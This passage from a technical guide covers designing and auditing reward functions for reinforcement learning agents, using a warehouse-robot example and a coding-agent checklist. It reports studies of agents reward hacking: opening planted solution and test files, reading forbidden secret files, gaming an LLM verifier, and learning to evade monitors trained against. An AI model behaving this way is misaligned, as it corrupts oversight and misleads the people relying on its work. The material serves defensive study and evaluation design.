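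Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, concludes that when breaking a safety rule earns more than keeping it, even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what people want. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to avoid detection, so the designer should keep at least one monitor out of the reward and use it only to count cheats.

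Wong and colleagues applied their findings to the medical and biography tasks, and some of the improved monitors reduced cheating to the level seen before training. All these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model that answered without writing out its reasoning.

### Planted loopholes

Cheating is easier to count when the designer knows exactly where it can happen. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added loopholes to text games and automatically recorded whenever an agent used one, so no person or model has to judge the agent's intentions from its transcript. In a word-guessing game, for instance, they hid the answer in a file that the agent could find and open.

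Models cheated more often as the games became harder. An explicit ban reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When three models played ten games in a row with their memory intact, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. A designer who tests only single, easy games will therefore underestimate the problem.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They placed the solution and tests in a folder named "admin" and varied the instructions. The table shows how often two of the five models opened these files.

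| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that may exist | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read the "admin" folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The middle row is the most realistic, because a designer can forbid cheating in general but can't name a loophole that nobody has found. The top row probably includes some innocent behaviour. For example, Claude Opus 5 read the tests in one task, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. But the method detects only the planted loopholes, so an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest.

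The rates also depend on the type of loophole. Four of the models cheated on 78% to 100% of problems with faulty tests, like those Vaid used, but on at most 2% of the tasks in another benchmark. The model that most often opened the planted files cheated least on the faulty tests. A designer should therefore plant several kinds of loophole. The rates go out of date quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

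During training, a designer can run the planted tasks on each saved version of the model and plot the rate. These tasks shouldn't contribute to the reward, or training would teach the model to use the planted loopholes. With only 89 tasks, small changes in the rate mean little. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's 15.9% is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 25%.

### A correct reward and the wrong aim

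A policy trained on a reward with no loopholes can still pursue the wrong goal, and no audit of its training attempts would reveal this. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* that reward hacking is visible during training, whereas this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, appears only when conditions change.

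Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent trained on a sound reward can still learn the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was exactly the intended task. In training, the character always started at the left and the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was using them to pursue a different goal.

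In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same return, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn whichever goal is simpler or brings more frequent feedback.

A plain success rate can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, but an agent that ignored coins would still have hit 55.50% of them by accident. Only the difference between these figures could suggest that the agent had partly learned to seek coins, and even that may just reflect better survival.

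Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. Given the accidental rate above, an agent that always ran right would miss the coin in less than 1% of all training levels and lose about 0.09 points per level out of 10. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, though, it kept heading for one corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

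The experiment supports the more general argument that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. The CoinRun agent sees only the picture on the screen, not the reward, and after training it can keep playing when nobody calculates a reward. In a new level, it repeats the behaviour that training strengthened, which may fit several aims. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

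Training can still produce agents that aim for a high reward. Meek and colleagues attribute the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in large part to agents trying to increase their reward. The designer can't tell from the reward function alone whether a particular model has learned this aim. Similarly, in the experiments with permission to cheat, models that earned the same reward by the same cheating went on to behave differently elsewhere.

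The designer therefore needs to test the agent on cases where the intended aim no longer coincides with what usually accompanies it. The first step is to list what always accompanies success in training, such as the right-hand end of the level. The next is to build cases where pursuing those things fails, and to compare the agent's score with that of a policy that ignores the intended aim. Some of these cases can go into training, while others should be held out for testing. For coding agents, passing tests usually accompanies correct software, but in the problems with a faulty test, correct software fails that test. An agent that has learned to aim for working software will leave the faulty test failing or report it.

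Such a test covers only the features that someone thought to separate from the goal. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish colour from shape, so a designer who cared about shape would have had to include rewarded lines of other colours and unrewarded yellow objects in training.

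## The questions applied in order to one reward

In this invented example, a warehouse robot stands beside a parcel and must pick it up, carry it ten cells and set it down at a delivery point within 200 steps. Each pick-up, put-down or one-cell move takes one step, and a delivery or a collision ends the run. The designer's first draft of the reward gives +1 for each pick-up, +0.1 for each step closer to the delivery point, +10 for a delivery and −5 for a collision.

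### The order of the checks

Checks on paper come first because they take minutes and need no robot. Probes come next, and they need a working delivery sensor but no training. A short training run then shows how the learner handles the reward, and audits of the full run can catch problems the earlier checks missed. Starting with training wastes work because changing the reward makes earlier training obsolete. It can also hide faults, since a learner that hasn't found a loophole behaves as if there were none. After every repair, the designer should recompute the ranking of outcomes.

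The list below combines the eleven questions from walkinglabs and Knox and colleagues with three more (numbers 9, 11 and 14).

| Question | Evidence required | Usual repair | What the repair can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On paper** | | | |
| 1. Has the designer written down the whole problem? | Somebody else can compute the return of any run | State the discount, step length, time limit and endings | A new ending rule can act as a hidden penalty |
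| 2. Can written rules express the task? | People who apply the rules to the same runs agree | Learn the disputed part from judgements | The agent can exploit the judges' mistakes |
| 3. Does the reward rank outcomes as people would? | Returns for pairs whose order people agree on | Change the reward for the misplaced outcome | The tolerated risk changes too |
| 4. Does it balance risk and safety as people would? | The indifference point, next to the failure rate people accept | Raise the penalty for failure | A beginner may stop trying |
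| 5. Can the agent collect reward without doing the task? | Total reward for loops and for stalling | Remove the bonus or pay it once | Reward may become too rare to learn from |
| 6. Does it leave out an outcome? | A list of outcomes from the people affected | Add the outcome | Double counting, or a new measure to exploit |
| 7. Does it count an outcome twice? | The effect of one event on every term | Merge or split the terms | A harm that only one term covered can drop out |
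| 8. Do intermediate rewards change the goal? | Shaping adds the same total to every run from the same start | Potential-based shaping, with zero potential at the end | A badly scaled potential can slow learning |
| **Probes** | | | |
| 9. Does the success check detect success? | Results of the five probes | Correct the check | A stricter check can reject good work |
| 10. Is success too rare to find? | Successes in untrained runs | Easier starts, demonstrations or guidance | The agent may learn habits that work only on easy cases |
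| **Short training run** | | | |
| 11. Does the learner receive the reward as written? | The ranking, recomputed from the rewards the learner received | Turn off clipping and rescale the learner's targets | Large rewards can still make learning noisy |
| 12. Did tuning fit the reward to one learner? | Task return with another algorithm and layout | Tune only a separate training reward | The training reward can have its own loopholes |
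| **Audits** | | | |
| 13. Does hard optimisation separate the reward from what people want? | A measure outside the reward, and people's review of sample runs | Stop early or close the loophole | The agent may find another loophole |
| 14. Has the agent learned the intended aim? | Tests that separate the aim from what usually accompanies it | Vary those features in training | Features that nobody varied can still mislead |

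### On paper

The parcel task has a natural end, so the designer adds up rewards without discounting. A late parcel counts as undelivered, which makes the 200-step limit part of the task. Written rules seem adequate for deliveries and collisions, and the returns under the first draft are easy to calculate.

| Run | Return |
|---|---|
| Delivers directly, in 12 steps | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 |
| Stays idle | 0 |
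| Crashes halfway | 1 + 0.5 − 5 = −3.5 |
| Picks the parcel up and puts it down for 200 steps | 100 |
| Does the same for 188 steps, then delivers | 94 + 12 = 106 |

The crash ranks below staying idle, as it should. But picking up the parcel and putting it straight back earns 1 without changing anything, so the robot can earn 100 by repeating this without going anywhere. A larger delivery reward would not fix this, because the highest-scoring run would still spend 188 steps lifting and lowering the parcel before setting off.

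The reward also tolerates far too much risk. Driving and staying idle are equally good when the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{0-(-3.5)}{12-(-3.5)} = \frac{3.5}{15.5} \approx 0.23$$

so the reward favours sending the robot out even if 77% of its trips end in a crash.

Giving the bonus only for the first pick-up would stop the loop. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change how runs rank under a reward. Here, a robot that picked up the parcel and stood holding it would score 1, which is more than a robot would score for leaving the parcel on the shelf for somebody else to deliver. It is safer to drop both bonuses from the task reward and give +1 for a delivery.

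To set the collision penalty, the designer has to ask how many crashes people would accept. Suppose the answer is at most one in 1,000 trips. With a penalty of c, the indifference point is c/(1+c), which equals 0.999 when c is 999. The expected return is then the chance of a delivery minus 999 times the chance of a crash. Trips that end in neither add nothing, so the robot needs 999 deliveries to offset each crash. If it runs out of time on half its trips, it breaks even at about one crash in 2,000 trips.

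The reward still leaves out an outcome that people care about. A robot that throws the parcel onto the delivery point earns the full +1, even if the contents break. If people accept one damaged parcel in 100, the same formula gives −99 for damage. Simply adding this penalty would count some damage twice, because a crash that also broke the parcel would cost 1,098. The designer can avoid this by giving each run exactly one of four rewards when it ends:

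- 1 for an intact delivery
- 0 for no delivery
- −99 for a damaged parcel
- −999 for a collision

The designer should now recompute the risk. A robot that crashes on one trip in 1,000 and damages one parcel in 100 can deliver at most 98.9% of its parcels intact. Its expected return is 0.989 − 0.999 − 0.99 = −1, so it would score higher if it stayed parked. Each penalty was correct only if the other risk was zero. If people accept both risks together, roughly halving the penalties, to 494 and 49, brings the expected return to about zero. Suppose they choose the stricter original penalties.

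A simulator that doesn't model the contents of the box may not show damage to them. When an outcome can't be observed during training, Shi and Knox suggest measuring something that causes it, which here could be the largest force on the box. The designer then has to check that an ordinary firm grip doesn't count as damage.

### Adding guidance

Without the pick-up and step bonuses, the robot gets no reward for progress, so the designer adds guidance as a separate function, using potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If the potential is 0.05 for each step of progress along the 12-step route, picking up the parcel earns 0.05 and putting it back loses 0.05. After the tenth move the potential is 0.55, so the final put-down earns 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and the rewards for the whole delivery still add up to 1.

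The potential must be zero whenever an episode ends, including at the step limit, as Müller and Kudenko note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Otherwise, a robot that carried the parcel to the delivery point and never let go would keep 0.55 in reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) allows a nonzero potential at the end, but needs another procedure to recover the best policy.

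The size of the potential also affects learning, even though the theorem allows any size. If the designer reuses the first draft's 0.1 per step, the potential reaches 1.1 just before the put-down, so delivering the parcel earns 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. The total reward is still 1, but a learner whose estimates start at zero will at first rate delivery below actions it hasn't tried.

For such a learner, Müller and Kudenko's formula puts the potential between the reward for an ordinary step and the reward for reaching the goal, here between 0 and 1. They also tested an ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. A learner whose estimates started at 0 soon found a good route, but learners whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had not found one after 100,000 steps.

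### Probing the sensor and the untrained robot

The designer plans to detect deliveries with a pressure plate, which responds to any weight, not just the parcel's. A person can run the five probes by steering the robot with a remote control.

| Probe | What to try | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty attempt | Drive to the plate without the parcel | 0 |
| Reference solution | Make an ordinary delivery several times | 1 each time |
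| Second correct solution | Take another aisle and set the parcel down on its side | 1 |
| Deliberately wrong solution | Press the gripper on the plate, or deliver the wrong parcel | 0 |
| Search for hidden answers | See whether the robot's software can report a delivery itself | It can't |

Most of the scripted cheats in *Signed RL Environments* complete the whole task legitimately but add one violation, so that only the violation can explain a failing score. The equivalent here is a normal delivery, except that the robot drops and breaks the parcel, which should earn −99. The people who judge the probes should not see the plate's result. *POSEIDON* (2026), a project that builds training tasks for scientific agents, applies a similar rule to its expert auditors during their first review.

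If the gripper alone sets off the plate, the designer can add a scanner that reads the parcel's label. But the scanner may wrongly fail a parcel lying on its label, so the designer has to repeat the probes with correct deliveries. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a project on reviving old software, 24 of the 28 faults found in its verifiers were false fails and only two were false passes.

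Some of those verifiers set limits that agents could not meet by following the instructions, and running the reference solution did not reveal this. Suppose the plate requires the parcel to be within 5 mm of its centre, but the gripper is accurate only to 10 mm. A person placing the parcel by hand would pass, but the robot would pass only by luck. To find such limits, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* adds a probe that does each task exactly as instructed and records its accuracy.

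The designer then runs the untrained robot 100 times in a simulator, which takes at most 20,000 steps in total. Vasan and colleagues looked for ten early successes within that number of steps. Suppose the robot crashes 40 times and delivers only once, well short of ten. The guidance doesn't change this count, though it gives the robot something to learn from before its first delivery. The designer can also start half the training runs with the parcel already in the gripper. The robot's score should still come only from normal starts, because a robot that practises this way may never learn to pick up a parcel.

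### A short training run

The first question is whether the learner receives the reward as written. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so the same settings would work for games with very different scores. The paper acknowledged that the agent then couldn't tell large rewards from small ones.

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would undo the repair to the parcel reward. A crash and a damaged parcel would each give a reward of −1, and the indifference point for crashes would fall from 0.999 to 0.5. The reward would then favour sending out a robot that crashed on almost half its trips. Under the 2013 rule, a step of guidance worth 0.05 would also count as much as a delivery.

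Clipping makes an agent maximise how often it gets rewards instead of their total, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but clipping reduces this to 1. Their alternative leaves the rewards alone and rescales the values that the neural network learns to predict. It also adjusts the network so that rescaling doesn't change the predictions in their original units. If each new value has a weight of 1/10,000 in the running averages used for rescaling, no rescaled value can exceed 100 in magnitude, however large the penalty.

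Normalising the reward itself is riskier. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this can change the size of the shaping reward relative to the task reward. The designer should log both in the form the learner receives and recompute the ranking from those values.

Large penalties can also make learning noisy, as *CSPO* (2026) points out. If a robot crashes on one trip in 1,000 and delivers on all the others, its returns average zero with a standard deviation of about 32. Even an average over 1,000 trips will typically be off by about 1, the value of a delivery. The designer could instead have the learner maximise deliveries subject to a limit on crashes. This avoids the huge penalty but gives the robot little incentive to reduce crashes further once it is within the limit.

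In the short run, the robot may stop moving. With 40 crashes and one delivery in 100 trips, driving earns the untrained robot about −400 per trip, while standing still earns 0. *Trajectory First* (2025) found this kind of failure after greatly increasing the collision penalty in a button-pressing task. Robots trained with an existing method no longer touched the button, while those that started from motions already known to earn high reward still solved the task. *SEA-Nav* (2026), which reports similar caution in four-legged robots, repeatedly replays the moments before collisions.

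Fixing the problem by rewarding movement could let the parcel robot earn more by driving around than by delivering. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) gives a small walking robot 0.02 per step for moving forward, so that it doesn't stand still to avoid hitting walls. That bonus is minor because reaching the goal earns 100. With the same bonus, the parcel robot could earn up to 4 over 200 steps, compared with 1 for a delivery.

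Raising the penalty gradually during training, as Knox and colleagues propose, is safer. Leaving damage aside, if the robot delivers on a share p of its trips and crashes on a share q, driving earns more reward than standing still only while the penalty is below p/q. For the untrained robot, this limit is 1/40, or 0.025. A penalty that small would hardly discourage crashes, so the designer should start from a better policy, such as a hand-written controller. If the controller delivers on 90% of trips and crashes on 10%, the penalty can start just below 9. It can rise to almost 99 when the robot crashes on one trip in 100, and to 999 once it crashes less than once in 1,000.

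Many learners store past experience, so old crashes keep the penalty that applied when they happened. Bahrpeyma describes the same difficulty with potentials that change during training. For the crash penalty, the designer can recompute the stored rewards whenever the penalty changes.

The designer should repeat the run with a second algorithm and a different warehouse layout to see whether the training reward suits only one learner. Bahrpeyma also recommends training without guidance and with deliberately misleading guidance. The designer should compare all these runs on the task reward.

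### Auditing the full run

Some audits of the full run can be automated. Zarov and colleagues search their records for attempts with more than one final result, results accepted after the end, and rewards that aren't finite numbers. The parcel reward allows a stricter check. Only four task returns are possible, so any other value means a bug. A legitimate delivery takes at least 12 steps, so if the log shows a quicker one, the robot probably threw the parcel or fooled the sensor.

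Every successful run earns exactly 1, so the designer can't use the highest scores to choose which runs to inspect. The designer can instead watch the fastest deliveries and a random sample of the rest. Somebody should also open some of the delivered parcels and keep the results out of the reward. If the average reward rises while more of the opened parcels are damaged, the designer should stop training.

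The limit on crashes needs a large test of its own. By the 3/N rule, the robot must complete about 3,000 trips without a crash before the designer can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one in 1,000. If it crashes once, the test needs about 4,700 trips.

The last audit checks whether the robot learned the wrong aim. If the delivery point was always beside the east wall in training, the robot may have learned to carry parcels to the wall. The designer can test this by moving the delivery point to the middle of the floor.

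### The same list for a coding agent

For a coding agent rewarded by tests, an unwanted change elsewhere in the system is the equivalent of a damaged parcel. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests for this by making edits and seeing whether the verifiers catch them.

Some violations leave no trace in the final state. In one task from *Signed RL Environments*, agents had to replace a leaked access key without opening other services' secret files. Three Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, typically while searching for leftover copies of the old key. The reward detected this because it used a record of which files the agents had opened. When the instructions repeated the limit and said it also applied to searches, the agents never broke it in 24 attempts.

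A verifier that includes a language model also needs auditing during training. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, an agent trained with an early version of the verifier learned to insert increasingly complex code into its answers until the judging model accepted wrong ones. Adding a style check stopped this.

GRPO can undo the effect of making a penalty larger, much as clipping does. It rescales rewards within each group, so when a group contains only successes and penalised failures, a penalty of 999 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

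| Question | Check for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Whole problem | State the time limit, tools, internet access and score for a technical failure |
| 2. Written rules | Use tests for behaviour and people's judgements for readability |
| 3. Ranking | A correct fix should beat no change, and no change should beat a fix that breaks something else |
| 4. Risk | With 1 for a correct fix and 0 for reporting failure, −19 for a wrong fix tolerates one wrong fix in 20 |
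| 5. Reward without the task | Try constant outputs, edited tests and programs that exit early |
| 6. Missing outcomes | Compare every changed file, record and service with what the task required |
| 7. Double counting | Don't let ten tests of one function outweigh a single test of another |
| 8. Intermediate rewards | Check that partial credit can't exceed the reward for a complete fix |
| 9. Success check | Submit two different correct fixes and several plausible wrong ones |
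| 10. Rare success | Count passes before training, and inspect the tests for tasks that never pass |
| 11. Reward received | Examine the advantages after group normalisation as well as the raw rewards |
| 12. One learner | Train a second model or use another algorithm, and compare results on hidden tests |
| 13. Hard optimisation | Track hidden tests during training and have people read high-scoring fixes |
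| 14. Intended aim | Include tasks where correct software fails a visible test |
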